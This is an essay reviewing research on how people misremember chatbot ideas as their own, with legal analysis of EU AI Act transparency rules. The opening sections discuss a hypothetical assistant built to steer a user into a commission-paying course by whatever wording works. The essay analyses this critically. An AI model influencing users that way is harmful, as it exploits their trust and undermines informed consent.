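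Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals that person's own reasons for doing so. On this account, an assistant designed to maximise enrolments by whatever wording works best is manipulative even if its provider discloses the payment, while one designed to set out the real reasons for and against the course might not be, even if the provider keeps the payment secret. Susser and colleagues' definition would tend to give the opposite answers. Klenk's account is better at identifying systems whose developers did not intend to hide anything but did not care how they got results, but worse at explaining what is wrong with the secret payment.

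### What consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, but they do not agree on which influences are manipulative. With AI assistants, it helps to ask what the person is consenting to.

Leila can consent to using an assistant if she knows that it is an AI, roughly what it does, that it can be wrong and what happens to the information she types. A notice at the start can tell her this. Her consent remains valid if she later forgets which ideas came from the assistant, just as a patient's consent to an operation remains valid if he forgets afterward what he discussed with the surgeon.

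Consent to being influenced requires more than endorsement. Anyone who asks for career advice accepts that the answer may affect what they want, but a person who opens a writing tool to fix their grammar has not agreed to let it change their opinion of the death penalty. To consent, they would need to know that the tool may affect their views as well as their wording, and whether it has been set up to favour a side. They should also know that knowing this may not protect them. Someone who accepts a biased assistant because they expect to discount its bias is relying on an assumption that the autocomplete experiments call into question.

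To consent to a decision such as signing the course contract, Leila has to understand what she is committing to, what it costs and what the main alternatives are. She also needs to know any fact about the advice that would give her good reason to reconsider, such as the payment. If the assistant had no stake in her choice, she can give valid consent without knowing who first proposed the plan.

A notice at the start may fail to protect this last kind of consent, even if it is accurate and people read it. Suppose the provider had told Leila, before she typed anything, that it earned commission on some courses. Eight months later, she thinks the plan was her own idea, so she has no reason to connect it with that notice. If participants in *The AI Memory Gap* had relied on memory to find the chatbot's ideas and double-check them, they would have missed most of those they had written up themselves.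 People may be better at remembering where a career plan came from, but the notice would still help only those who remember.

The provider or the training company could solve this by disclosing the commission again when Leila enrols. She would then learn about it before committing, whether or not she remembered the original conversation. This works only when someone knows the referral came from the assistant. If Leila finds the course on her own months later, the company may have no way to know this.

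### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025.

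Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency obligations that apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission has also adopted guidance on these obligations, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). This guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the guidance, a system that complies with Article 50 may still be banned under Article 5.

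Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive systems so that people learn by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The guidelines say that one prominent notice will probably be enough in most cases, but that providers should give periodic reminders in riskier contexts, such as health or financial advice, AI companions and long conversations with people in distress. These reminders tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not which of their ideas came from it.

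The guidelines also exclude text auto-completion from Article 50(1) because they do not count it as direct interaction. Tools like those that shifted people's opinions in the autocomplete experiments would therefore not need to provide this notice. Users usually already know that such a tool is an AI, but participants in those experiments did not notice the tool's bias.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. But the European Commission says they do not have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. A mark on a chatbot's text also does not identify an idea that a person has taken from it and put in their own words.

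The rules do more to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI than to reveal whose interests it serves. The guidelines say that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, should disclose on whose behalf they are acting. That would help someone dealing with a seller's agent, but it does not clearly cover an assistant that works for Leila while its provider earns commission from someone else. Article 5 might apply if the assistant deceived her into a decision that was likely to cause significant harm, such as taking on a large debt for a worthless qualification. It would probably not apply if the course was merely second best.

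Consumer law may fill part of this gap. The guidelines note that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service, and an undisclosed commission might count as one. But neither Article 5 nor Article 50 requires anyone to tell Leila, when she signs the contract, that the plan she remembers as her own began as an assistant's suggestion.

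## Whether developing an idea makes people remember it as theirs

By the time Leila enrols on her course, she has spent eight months turning the assistant's suggestion into a plan, and that work may be part of the reason she remembers the idea as her own. If so, it bears on the dispute over whether people are more likely to claim an AI's ideas than to credit it with theirs. Hollins and colleagues found a larger share of source errors in lists of a partner's ideas than in lists of people's own, so by that measure people gave ideas away more often than they claimed them. When they counted errors by who had thought of each idea, neither kind was consistently more common. But their participants did nothing further with a partner's answers, whereas people who use a chatbot often go on working with the suggestions they like.

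Psychologists at the University of Plymouth have studied this since the mid-2000s. They reasoned that someone accused of plagiarism in real life has probably spent time developing the idea, rather than hearing it once and repeating it. So they added a stage to Brown and Murphy's design. After the group produced its ideas and before the memory test, each person did different kinds of work on different ideas.

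### Improving ideas and picturing them

Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, had people think of improvements to a quarter of their group's ideas, picture and rate another quarter, listen again to a third quarter, and do nothing more with the rest. A week later, people were more likely to claim another person's idea as their own if they had improved it, but not if they had pictured it. According to Perfect and Stark, one round of improvement can triple the number of such claims. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which offered people money to avoid plagiarism.

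In a 2008 experiment by Stark and Perfect, people who improved ideas twice claimed them as their own up to 13 times as often as untreated ideas. This could still be a minority of the improved ideas. If people claimed 2 percent of untreated ideas, for example, 13 times that rate would be about a quarter. A longer delay before the test also increased the effect of improving ideas. Neither repetition nor delay made people claim more of the ideas they had only pictured.

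In the 2005 experiment, people recalled more of their own ideas after improving or picturing them, and were less likely to offer an old idea as new. Someone who has improved another person's idea may therefore remember that it came up before but be wrong about who thought of it.

### The size of the effect

Perfect and Stark's first 2012 experiment shows how much improving an idea can affect whether people remember it as theirs. Each group of four students produced 64 unusual uses for everyday objects. The researchers divided these equally among four treatments, so each treatment covered four of a student's own ideas and 12 from the other members.

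Students wrote down three ways to make each idea in one set more useful in their own lives, and three ways to make each idea in another set more useful to someone aged 65 or over. They rated how easy each idea in a third set was to picture and how effective it would be. They did not see the last set again. A week later, they tried to list their own original ideas.

| What students did with the ideas | Own ideas recalled, out of 4 | Others' ideas claimed, out of 12 | Share of others' ideas claimed |
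|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.41 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Pictured them | 2.81 | 0.50 | 4% |
| Improved them for their own use | 2.37 | 1.37 | 11% |
| Improved them for an older adult | 2.37 | 1.35 | 11% |

Students claimed as their own about five times as many improved ideas as untreated ones. The difference between pictured and untreated ideas was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which used ideas about university and student life, students claimed about 5 percent of untreated ideas, a similar share of pictured ideas, and 13 percent of improved ideas.

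Perfect and Stark describe the effect as a doubling because they also count wrongly claimed ideas as a share of the ideas students listed. By that measure, the error rate in the first experiment rose from about 16 to 36 percent. Students had also improved some of their own ideas and remembered those better, which made their lists longer and errors a smaller share of them.

### Why the rates differ from those for AI

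In *The AI Memory Gap*, people claimed as their own 62 percent of the chatbot ideas they had developed themselves. This figure is not directly comparable with the 11 percent, which comes from a recall test and is a share of all 12 ideas, including any that a student had completely forgotten. Zindulka and colleagues used a recognition test, counted only the solutions people recognised, and gave them just two possible sources to choose from.

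The gap narrows when both results are expressed as a share of the ideas people claimed as their own. About 36 percent of the improved ideas that students listed as their own were someone else's, in groups where other people's ideas outnumbered each student's by three to one. The error rates in the AI experiment imply that, if a chatbot's ideas had outnumbered people's own by the same ratio, about two thirds of the ideas people claimed would have been the chatbot's.

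The difference between recall and recognition probably doesn't explain everything that remains. In 2007, Stark and Perfect replaced the recall test with one that asked people directly where each idea came from. Improving an idea still made people more likely to claim it as their own, according to the abstract reprinted in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* (Sinha, Singh and Kumar, 2009). Elliman reports that people in that study claimed 8.8 percent of the ideas they had improved, 3.3 percent of those they had pictured and 3.1 percent of those they had only encountered again.

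Elliman's project included a similar test, in which 36 people heard ideas read out and said where each had come from. They claimed as their own 17 percent of the partner's ideas for which they had thought of one improvement, compared with 3 percent of untreated ideas. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Both rates for improved ideas are far below 62 percent, even though these were not recall tests. But Elliman's participants could also answer that an idea was new, or that they had only read it aloud, so they had more ways to avoid claiming it. They also judged the original idea, whereas participants in the AI experiment judged a sentence that they had often written themselves.

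A comparison within the AI experiment avoids most of these problems. People claimed 62 percent of the chatbot's ideas as their own when they had written the sentence about them, and 21 percent when the chatbot had written it. This threefold difference is similar to the effect of one round of improvement. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of developing an idea from the effect of seeing one's own writing at the test.

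### Testing the other explanations

The results for picturing ideas count against the simplest explanation, which is that improved ideas are more familiar and people mistake familiarity for ownership. Picturing strengthened memory as well as improving did, since students recalled at least as many of their own ideas after it, but it did not reliably increase claims of ownership.

Improving an idea also adds detail, and people might claim the idea as their own because they remember it so richly. For example, someone improving the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might carve and paint the brick and mount it on cork to protect the floor. Stark and Perfect (2006), in *Elaboration inflation*, tested this explanation by having one person improve an idea and another picture the improved version, so that the second person met the same detail without producing it. A week later, people claimed the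 ideas they had only pictured no more often than ideas they had done nothing with, but they again claimed ideas they had improved themselves at a high rate.

In another 2008 experiment, Perfect and Stark tested whether people claim improved ideas as their own because the ideas have become better. They told participants that judges had rated the group's ideas, but had assigned the ratings arbitrarily. Participants wrote three improvements to each "good" idea, one to each "very good" idea, and none to those labelled "excellent" or merely "satisfactory". Claims rose with the number of improvements and did not depend on the ratings, so apparent quality does not seem to explain them. The ratings described the original ideas, though, so people could still have come to prefer their own improved versions.

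The 2012 experiments tested whether personal relevance was responsible. A student who improves the brick doorstop may imagine it in their own home, in a colour they like, and later take these personal details as evidence that the idea was theirs. If so, improving it for an older person should have led to fewer such claims. The two averages were almost identical in the first experiment, at 1.37 and 1.35, and both were 1.59 in the second. With fewer than 30 students in each experiment, a small difference could have gone undetected. Some students may also have pictured a grandparent's home, which would have made the details personal. But personal relevance is unlikely to explain most of an effect this large.

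### The same traces as inventing

Perfect and Stark favour the explanation that improving an idea leaves the same kind of mental record as inventing one. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a café owner rent out the back room to language teachers. The owner then works out that beginners' classes would suit the quiet hours and that a curtain would keep out the noise of the coffee machine. The owner now remembers both reading the suggestion and thinking about classes and curtains.

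A week later, the owner remembers thinking about the idea but not reading it on the screen. Having thought hard about an idea is usually good evidence of having come up with it, so the owner claims it as their own. If the owner had pictured the room full of students instead, they would remember a visual image, which is easier to distinguish from the work of inventing an idea.

This explains why it didn't matter whom students improved an idea for, since they had to think of improvements either way. It also explains why extra detail from someone else had no effect. The effect of delay fits too, if people forget how they heard an idea sooner than they forget working on it.

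The evidence for this account comes mostly from ruling out other explanations, because the experiments did not measure what people remembered about coming up with each idea. Writing three improvements also takes more time and effort than giving two ratings. The researchers matched the amount of detail in improved and pictured ideas, but apparently not the effort. If effort itself makes an idea feel like one's own, a difficult task that involves no invention might have a similar effect.

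Some claims may not be memory errors. Students in the 2012 experiments had to list the ideas they had produced in the first session, and they had written their improvements in that session too. A student who had designed a carved, painted doorstop might reasonably have thought that it counted. To prevent this confusion, Elliman moved participants to another room for the improvement stage and later reminded them that the test covered only ideas from the first room. They still claimed 9 percent of their partner's ideas that they had improved, compared with 2 percent of those they had read aloud or heard again and 5 percent of those they had not revisited. Improvement therefore made less difference than in the 2012 experiments, perhaps because people thought of only one improvement per idea.

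The effect may also depend on the kind of idea. *Source monitoring in musical tasks* (Rainsford, 2018) repeated the Plymouth design with melodies and found no evidence that improving a melody increased plagiarism by itself. Plagiarism did increase when people encountered a melody again, whatever they did with it. One suggested reason is that people learn music largely through exposure, without deliberately tracking its sources. The results for improving verbal ideas are therefore a better guide to planning with a chatbot than to composing with an AI music tool.

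### Claiming and giving away after improvement

If improving ideas only made their sources harder to tell apart, people should credit more of their own ideas to others as well as claim more of other people's. *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors* (Perfect, Field and Jones, 2009) tested both errors. Each participant and a partner took turns suggesting solutions to health and environmental problems. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and claimed to be an expert in one of the topics. Participants then improved half of each person's ideas. A day later, they tried to recall either their own ideas or their partner's.

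Improving ideas led people to make more errors when they listed their own ideas, but not when they listed their partner's. Hollins and colleagues report that people credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas, except among improved ideas, where claiming was more common. Overall, the two errors were about equally frequent. Hollins and colleagues say it is unsafe to conclude from this study which error is generally more common, because the partner's supposed expertise and the improvement stage could both have affected the results.

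Perfect and colleagues take the one-sided increase as evidence of mistaken ownership rather than general confusion about sources. One would also expect this increase if improving an idea resembles inventing one. Working on an idea would then add a sign that it was one's own, which is misleading only when the idea came from a partner.

The partner's claimed expertise did not affect how often people claimed the partner's ideas as their own, but made them more likely to offer those ideas as new. *The credibility of a source influences the rate of unconscious plagiarism* reports the same effect on new ideas when suggestions for reducing traffic accidents came from traffic planners instead of first-year students. The café owner may therefore ignore a good suggestion and months later think of it as a new idea. If the owner develops the suggestion, they are more likely to find it familiar but remember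 it as their own.

These results partly reconcile the two views. When people have left their partner's ideas alone, they may give away as many ideas as they claim, but their errors about ideas they have developed may be mostly claiming errors. Those are also the ideas others are likely to ask about. The business partner asks about the plan the café adopted, not the nine suggestions the owner dismissed. Even if the owner's errors balanced across the whole conversation, they could lean heavily towards claiming for the few suggestions that had consequences.

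### What counts as improvement in a chat

No one appears to have compared different ways of working on a chatbot's suggestions, so the expected effects below are inferences from experiments with human partners.

| What the user does | Closest activity in the experiments | Expected effect on claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Works out how to refine a suggestion or adapt it to their circumstances | Improving an idea | Increase |
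| Thinks of arguments for a suggestion | Improving an idea, though less closely | Probably an increase |
| Puts a suggestion into their own words | Summarising an idea | Uncertain |
| Picks the best suggestion from a list | Rating how effective an idea would be | Little or none |
| Reads the chatbot's development of its own suggestion | Picturing an idea that someone else improved | Little or none |
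| Rereads a suggestion | Hearing an idea again | Little or none |

The inference is strongest for refining and adapting, because the user has to think of something new to make the suggestion work. Arguing for a suggestion also requires new thoughts, but it can leave the idea unchanged, and the Plymouth experiments did not test it. The sentences participants wrote in *The AI Memory Gap* fall somewhere between the two, because participants had to elaborate on an idea but not necessarily improve it, and some did little more than restate it.

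Rewording is harder to classify. Elliman describes a 1988 study by Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann in which people translated or summarised unfamiliar ideas and then said whether they had already known them. The researchers proposed that people claim an idea more strongly as their own when they seem to have given it a new form. If so, a user who rewrites a suggestion may be more likely to claim it than one who pastes it into a document, even if neither changes the content.

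Many requests to a chatbot also split the work of improving an idea. If the owner types "make this cheaper" and the chatbot proposes sharing the room between two teachers, the owner has identified the problem but the chatbot has solved it. Reading that solution should have little effect on whether the owner remembers the idea as their own, if the results for ideas improved by someone else also apply here. If the owner thinks of sharing the room and the chatbot only writes it up, the owner has done the improving. Two conversations of the same length that end in the same plan could therefore leave people with very different memories of whose idea it was.

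The inference could also fail because a chatbot is not a member of the group. In Elliman's experiment, people hardly ever claimed ideas that their partner had read from a card, even after improving them. Elliman suggests that when their partner was thinking, people were busy preparing their own next idea and so paid less attention to who said what. A chatbot's list may be more like the card, since the user can read it without having to take a turn.

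### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test the inference, researchers could have a person and a chatbot take turns suggesting an equal number of short ideas. Software would then randomly assign each idea, whether the person's or the chatbot's, to one kind of further work or to none. The person might improve the idea, argue for it, reword it, picture it, or read an improvement written by the chatbot. Random assignment matters because users normally choose which suggestions to develop, and may choose those closest to what they were already thinking.

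A week later, participants would see the original wording of each idea, without anything they had written about it. New ideas would be mixed in, and participants would say whether each idea was theirs, the chatbot's or new. A second group would recall their own ideas and the chatbot's in separate lists, so that researchers could compare the results with the Plymouth experiments. A third group would go through the same steps with a human partner in an identical chat window, to show whether the AI made a difference.

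If improving an idea resembles inventing one, people should claim more of the chatbot's ideas as their own after improving them than after picturing them or reading the chatbot's improvements, but should not credit more of their own ideas to the chatbot. If both errors increased, improving ideas would seem to make people worse at telling sources apart in general. If improving ideas made no difference once people could no longer see their own sentences, the high rate in *The AI Memory Gap* would probably be due more to the wording shown at the test than to the work people had done on the ideas.

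## Whether memory keeps a chatbot apart from oneself, and what else raises errors

Most research on why people claim others' ideas as their own after improving them has used human partners. A chatbot's ideas could be easier or harder to tell from one's own than another person's. People confuse sources more often when the sources are similar, so the difficulty depends largely on how much a chatbot's suggestions resemble the user's own thoughts.

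Some differences between a chatbot and its user could help the user remember which ideas were the chatbot's. A chatbot produces ten suggestions in a few seconds, arranges them in tidy lists and uses phrases the user never would. The café owner might remember that an idea was the chatbot's because it came under the heading "community engagement". But if a friend suggests renting out the back room, the owner may also remember the friend's face and voice, or where the friend sat. The chatbot's suggestion is only text, in the same window as everything else it wrote that week. It is also an answer to the owner's own question. If the owner asks what to do with the back room and the chatbot suggests language lessons, the owner will correctly remember having thought about the back room first, and may then mistake the lessons for their own idea.

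### Working with a computer partner

Long before ChatGPT appeared, Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" on word-search puzzles. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, they reported substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had found in groups that named examples of categories.

The task changed along with the partner, so this result may not mean that people easily confuse a computer with themselves. Every word in a puzzle comes from the same grid of letters, and either the person or the computer could have found it. Someone who names "heron" as a bird may be thinking of one they saw on a canal, whereas a word found in a grid brings little else to mind. People might have made just as many errors on these puzzles with a human partner. Marsh and Bower also found that the amount of plagiarism depended on how thoroughly people had taken in the words, which fits the view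 that the material mattered.

Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, used puzzles to test the effect of resemblance. In one experiment, they made people's solutions harder to distinguish from their partner's, and people asked to recall their own solutions more often claimed the partner's. In another, they made the solutions easier to distinguish, and these errors fell. Neither change affected how often people offered an old solution as new.

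Landau and Marsh attribute this to the information each task requires. A person can avoid offering an old idea as new just by noticing that it is familiar, but to list only their own ideas, they also have to remember something that separates those ideas from the partner's. If this holds for chatbots, a distinctive style might help the café owner remember who suggested the language teachers. The style would not stop an owner who had forgotten the suggestion from proposing it a month later as new.

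### Remembering wording and remembering ideas

People seem to find it easier to tell a chatbot's wording from their own than to tell its ideas from their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues estimated from participants' answers that they remembered the source of 62 percent of the sentences they recognised, but only 39 percent of the ideas.

Part of this advantage probably arose because the test showed people the sentences. A participant who had forgotten who wrote a sentence could still work out from its spelling or tone that the chatbot had produced it, and the statistical model would count this as remembering. In either case, the clue is in the wording, so it disappears once the café owner has described the plan to a business partner in their own words.

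An idea's content can also point to its source. About 11 percent of the participants said they had considered content, taking highly technical terms or very creative ideas as signs of AI. This helps people recognize suggestions they could not have thought of, but it helps less with suggestions that fit their own knowledge and taste, which are probably the ones they adopt most often.

Even exact wording is a poor clue to its source when it has no personal style. Zindulka and colleagues cite a study of code repositories in which people who program for their own purposes often mistook copied snippets for their own work. People might likewise mistake an assistant's spreadsheet formula or standard contract clause for their own, because it would look much the same whoever had written it.

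### Whether people register that a source is an AI

To remember that an idea came from an AI, people must first notice that it did. Metzger and colleagues tested whether people notice this unprompted, using a method called "Who Said What?". Social psychologists devised the method in 1978 and have used it to find out whether people automatically sort others by attributes such as gender or age. People who sort by gender will tend to confuse one woman with another, and seldom with a man.

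Someone who remembered only that a statement came from an AI would confuse one AI site with another. The 101 participants saw 84 trivia statements across six websites while imagining they were preparing for a pub quiz. A surprise test then mixed those statements with 42 new ones.

A statistical model separated what people remembered from what they guessed. People had a 0.79 chance of recognising a statement without guessing. When they recognised one, their chance of remembering the particular website was 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When they did not remember the website, their chance of remembering whether the source was AI or human was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. When they remembered neither, they guessed an AI site 51 percent of the time.

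These figures can be combined to show how often people would choose the right kind of site for a statement they recognised:

AI statements = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.51 = 0.51

Human statements = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.49) = 0.57

Random guessing would give 0.50. The study does not establish that people remember human sources better than AI sources, because the gap between the two estimates is only about twice the standard error of each (0.06 for AI sites and 0.05 for human sites).

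Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may have ignored sources altogether. Preparing for a quiz gives people a reason to learn facts, but not to remember where they read them. The researchers also chose the sites based on a pilot study and didn't tell participants that three carried AI content, so some participants may not have thought of those three as AI sources. A planned follow-up in the United States will make the sources more prominent.

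Stating the source outright does not guarantee that people notice it. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition. For about half of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT had written it. Participants then rated the text, drafted a message to a friend about it, and reported whether it had named its author. Only 41.5 percent of those shown the note were aware of the source. The others may have skipped the note or forgotten it within minutes. Either way, they would have been unable to report the source a week later.

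*Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how source labels affect people's judgments of faulty arguments, found much greater awareness. When a comment was labelled as written by AI, 86.4 percent of participants identified the source correctly. The figure fell to 67.3 percent for comments labelled as written by AI with human assistance, which some participants described as written by a human with AI assistance. People evidently can take in a label, but they have more trouble when the source is partly human and partly AI, as it is in much work with a chatbot.

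People who open a chatbot and type a question have chosen their source, so they are probably more aware of it than people who read a note below a text. The results from Metzger's and König's teams therefore apply better to AI summaries above search results than to conversations with a chatbot. They suggest that people who pick up an idea from such a summary may never have known it came from an AI.

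### Delay and going over an idea again

In Hollins and colleagues' experiments with human pairs, people claimed more of their partner's answers as their own, and credited more of their own answers to their partner, after a week than after a day. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* reports that the length of delay also reliably affected plagiarism when the partner was a computer.

No study appears to have varied how long people wait before being asked whether an idea was theirs or a chatbot's. Zindulka and colleagues tested everyone after about six days, so their results cannot show how quickly people forget which ideas came from the chatbot. Errors could already be common the next day, particularly for ideas that people had written up themselves, or could build up over months.

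*Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) reports that people confused sources more after going over their memories repeatedly, or for a long time, without considering where each one came from. This happened both when people recalled freely and when they had to give a set number of answers, so a change in how readily they guessed cannot fully explain the increase.

Leila, the nurse who retrained after an assistant suggested a career in health data, would have gone over her plan dozens of times in eight months, thinking about fees, hours and statistics, with little reason to think about who first proposed it. Each time, she could have strengthened her memory of the plan but not of its source. The experiment did not involve plans or AI, but it suggests that the ideas people care about most are not necessarily the ones whose origin they remember best.

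### Resemblance, distraction and the partner's presence

In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found that how often people mistook others' answers for their own depended on how similar the sources were, whether people were distracted, and the setting in which they recalled the answers. People plagiarised a partner of the same sex more than one of a different sex, and plagiarised more when they recalled the answers alone than when the partner was present.

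*Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* followed up the findings on resemblance and presence by examining how often people claimed a partner's answers as their own or credited their own to the partner. Pairs named examples of categories such as fruit or clothing and, according to Jarrett, came back a week later. People who had worked with someone of the same sex made more source errors when they tried to recall only their own answers or only their partner's. When participants recalled both at once, in separate lists, the partner's sex made no difference.

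To study the effect of a partner's presence, the researchers had people report everything that came to mind and mark which answers fitted the task. People thought of as many answers with the partner in the room as without, but they accepted fewer of them. So the partner's presence made people check their answers more strictly but did not improve what they retrieved. The stricter checking also disappeared when people recalled both sides together.

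A chatbot has no sex, but it can resemble its user in other ways. Many people ask an assistant to write in their own style, which removes some of the features that would later identify its text. An open chat is roughly equivalent to the partner's presence. An owner who lists the ideas behind a plan with the chat still open would be reminded that the chatbot took part, even without scrolling back, but would not have that reminder when working from a finished document a month later.

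A simple precaution is to recall both sides' ideas together. The café owner's business partner could ask what the owner suggested and what the chatbot suggested, instead of asking "was that your idea?" But this removed only the extra errors due to resemblance or absence. People who sorted their own and a partner's answers into two columns a week later still misplaced about a fifth of them. People also made many errors in Zindulka and colleagues' test, even though both possible sources were on the screen for every idea.

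The evidence on distraction comes only from studies in which the other source was a person. A user who reads a chatbot's answer during a meeting or while cooking would probably lose track of its source more easily than one who gives it full attention, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Credible sources

*The credibility of a source influences the rate of unconscious plagiarism*, which compared ideas from a more credible source, traffic planners, with ideas from first-year students, also tested people's memory. In the two experiments where people offered more of the planners' ideas as new, they remembered those ideas no better than the students' in free recall. When asked which group an idea had come from, they were no more or less accurate for the planners' ideas.

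One possible reason is that people solving a problem look for good solutions, so they more readily accept a sensible idea from an expert when it comes to mind. If so, a user who trusts a chatbot would be more likely to repeat its suggestions as new ideas, but no more likely to answer wrongly when asked where a particular suggestion came from. A user who distrusts chatbots might repeat fewer suggestions in this way, and trust varies a good deal between people and tasks.

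*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* measured how much people changed their answers on a memory test in response to a partner's answers. The partner was either an AI or a human, with a reputation for being right six or eight times out of ten. The results show whose information people adopt, but not whether they later remember where they got it.

### Thinking about origin while producing ideas

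Experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks show that people can use much less than they know about where an idea came from. *Unconscious Plagiarism Within the Couple* (Shearer, 2004), a thesis that Marsh supervised, summarises one of their procedures. People in groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later, they had to produce four new solutions to each problem and were clearly told to avoid anything that had come up before, but 21 percent of their solutions repeated old ones.

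Participants then labelled each statement as their own from the previous week, a peer's from that week, or new. They labelled as their own only about 0.5 to 6 percent of the ideas they had just repeated.

A person who asks "have I seen this before?" while writing might therefore catch many of a chatbot's old suggestions before presenting them as new. The question may help less with suggestions the person has developed. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* were asked directly where each idea they recognised came from, and still claimed as their own most of the chatbot's ideas that they had written up. Marsh, Landau and Hicks's participants had not developed their peers' ideas, so they had no memory of such work to mislead them.

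### Ideas in one's own area

Shearer's own experiment tested whether people claim more of a partner's advice as their own idea when it concerns an area they regard as theirs. Each member of 35 dating couples named two specific problems. In 18 couples, the problems came from areas where the person felt more experienced than their partner and wanted control, and in the other 17, from areas where they did not. The partner wrote ten pieces of advice, which an experimenter read out. Soon afterwards, each person listed ten ways of dealing with the problems and said whose idea each was.

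When the problem was in their own area, people closely repeated a piece of advice and called it entirely their own in about 3.7 of the ten cases, compared with 2.5 when it was not. Shearer argues that advice in an area that matters to someone threatens their self-image, and that claiming it as their own reduces the threat.

A simpler explanation is that people have usually thought more about problems in their own area, so they are more likely to have had the same idea already. Shearer also counted the solutions that closely matched the advice and that people said they had held for at least two or three weeks. These made up an average of 4.1 of the ten solutions a person listed when the problem was in their own area, compared with 2.6 when it was not. Shearer treats these answers as false memories, but many could have been true. No group listed solutions without hearing advice, so the experiment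 cannot show how often people would have come up with the same ones anyway.

The same difficulty arises when an expert uses a chatbot. An accountant who asks for ways to cut a client's costs will recognise several of the suggestions from earlier work. If the accountant later claims one of them as their own, researchers can see from the chat log that the chatbot wrote it, but not that the accountant had already used it for years. To test whether professional pride leads people to claim an AI's ideas, researchers would need to record what participants knew before they used the chatbot.

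### Chat windows, inline suggestions, voice and long memory

The form of an assistant affects several of these conditions at once. In a chat window, the assistant's contribution begins in a separate place, and the user has to copy or reword it. Inline suggestions appear within the user's own document, where the user accepts or overwrites them word by word. Zindulka and colleagues expect this to make the finished text look uniform and its sources harder to tell apart. Writers are also thinking about the next sentence rather than where the last one came from.

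A spoken assistant sounds different from its user, so its voice should be a better clue to the source than text is. Brown and Murphy found less plagiarism when people spoke their answers than when they wrote them, although this concerned people's own answers and not a partner's voice. But people often talk to an assistant while walking or driving, and distraction could cancel the advantage. Remembering the voice will also not help much if the user heard the idea only once and then spent a month developing it.

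Assistants that remember earlier conversations could lead people to credit them more often with ideas that were the person's own. Suppose that in March the café owner mentions the idea of holding chess evenings, and in June the assistant includes it in a list of suggestions. If the owner has forgotten the first conversation, the idea will seem to be the assistant's. Saying that the idea came from the owner would reduce this risk. Assistants with long memories also bring up old ideas repeatedly, which could increase confusion if nobody mentions where the ideas came from.

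No experiment has tested the predictions in the last four columns. They are inferences from studies with human partners or, for repeated remembering, from general memory research.

| Condition | Effect with human partners | Tested with AI? | Chat window | Inline suggestions | Voice | Long memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner resembles oneself | More source errors, unless people recall both sides together | Not directly | More errors about ideas than about wording | More errors, because the text looks uniform | Fewer errors, because the voices differ | More errors if it copies the user's style |
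| Longer delay | More claiming and more giving away | Only at about six days | More errors of both kinds | More errors of both kinds | More errors of both kinds | More errors, especially when the user's old ideas return |
| Distraction | More claiming | No | More errors when the user is multitasking | More errors, because attention is on the writing | More errors when the user is on the move | Depends on how the person uses it |
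| Partner absent at recall | More claiming, unless people recall both sides together | No | More errors once the chat is closed | More errors, because nothing in the text recalls the assistant | More errors once the conversation is over | Fewer errors while the user is talking to it |
| Credible source | More old ideas offered as new, with no change on source tests | Only for whether people adopt its answers | More repeats by users who trust it | Uncertain, because users may not judge each suggestion | More repeats by users who trust it | More repeats if trust grows with use |
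| Attention to origin while producing ideas | Fewer old ideas offered as new | No | Fewer repeats if users stop to ask | Little benefit, because users seldom stop | Fewer repeats if users stop to ask | Fewer repeats if it points out old ideas |
| Repeated remembering without considering the source | Not tested with partners, but more source errors in memory tasks | No | More errors about plans the user returns to | Little effect on passing phrases | More errors about plans the user returns to | More errors, unless it says whose idea each was |
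| Idea falls in one's own area | More claiming, though many claims may be true | No | More claims, some of them correct | More claims, some of them correct | More claims, some of them correct | More claims, which earlier chats could help to check |

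## Whether wrong statements about AI use come from forgetting, and what records can do

When the café owner tells the business partner that renting out the back room was "my idea", the owner may have forgotten that the chatbot suggested it. The owner may also remember but think that a chatbot's suggestion doesn't count, or prefer not to mention it. The partner hears the same claim in all three cases. A saved chat would help an owner who has forgotten, but it would do little for one who thinks software needs no credit, and an owner who wants to hide the chatbot's part can leave the chat unopened.

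### Leaving out the AI without forgetting it

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) found that people often failed to credit an AI in the same session they used it. In an experiment in July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imagined trip to New York and posted them on a blog-style website. They each wrote one postcard themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI-written postcard, chose another from three versions, and used the last as written.

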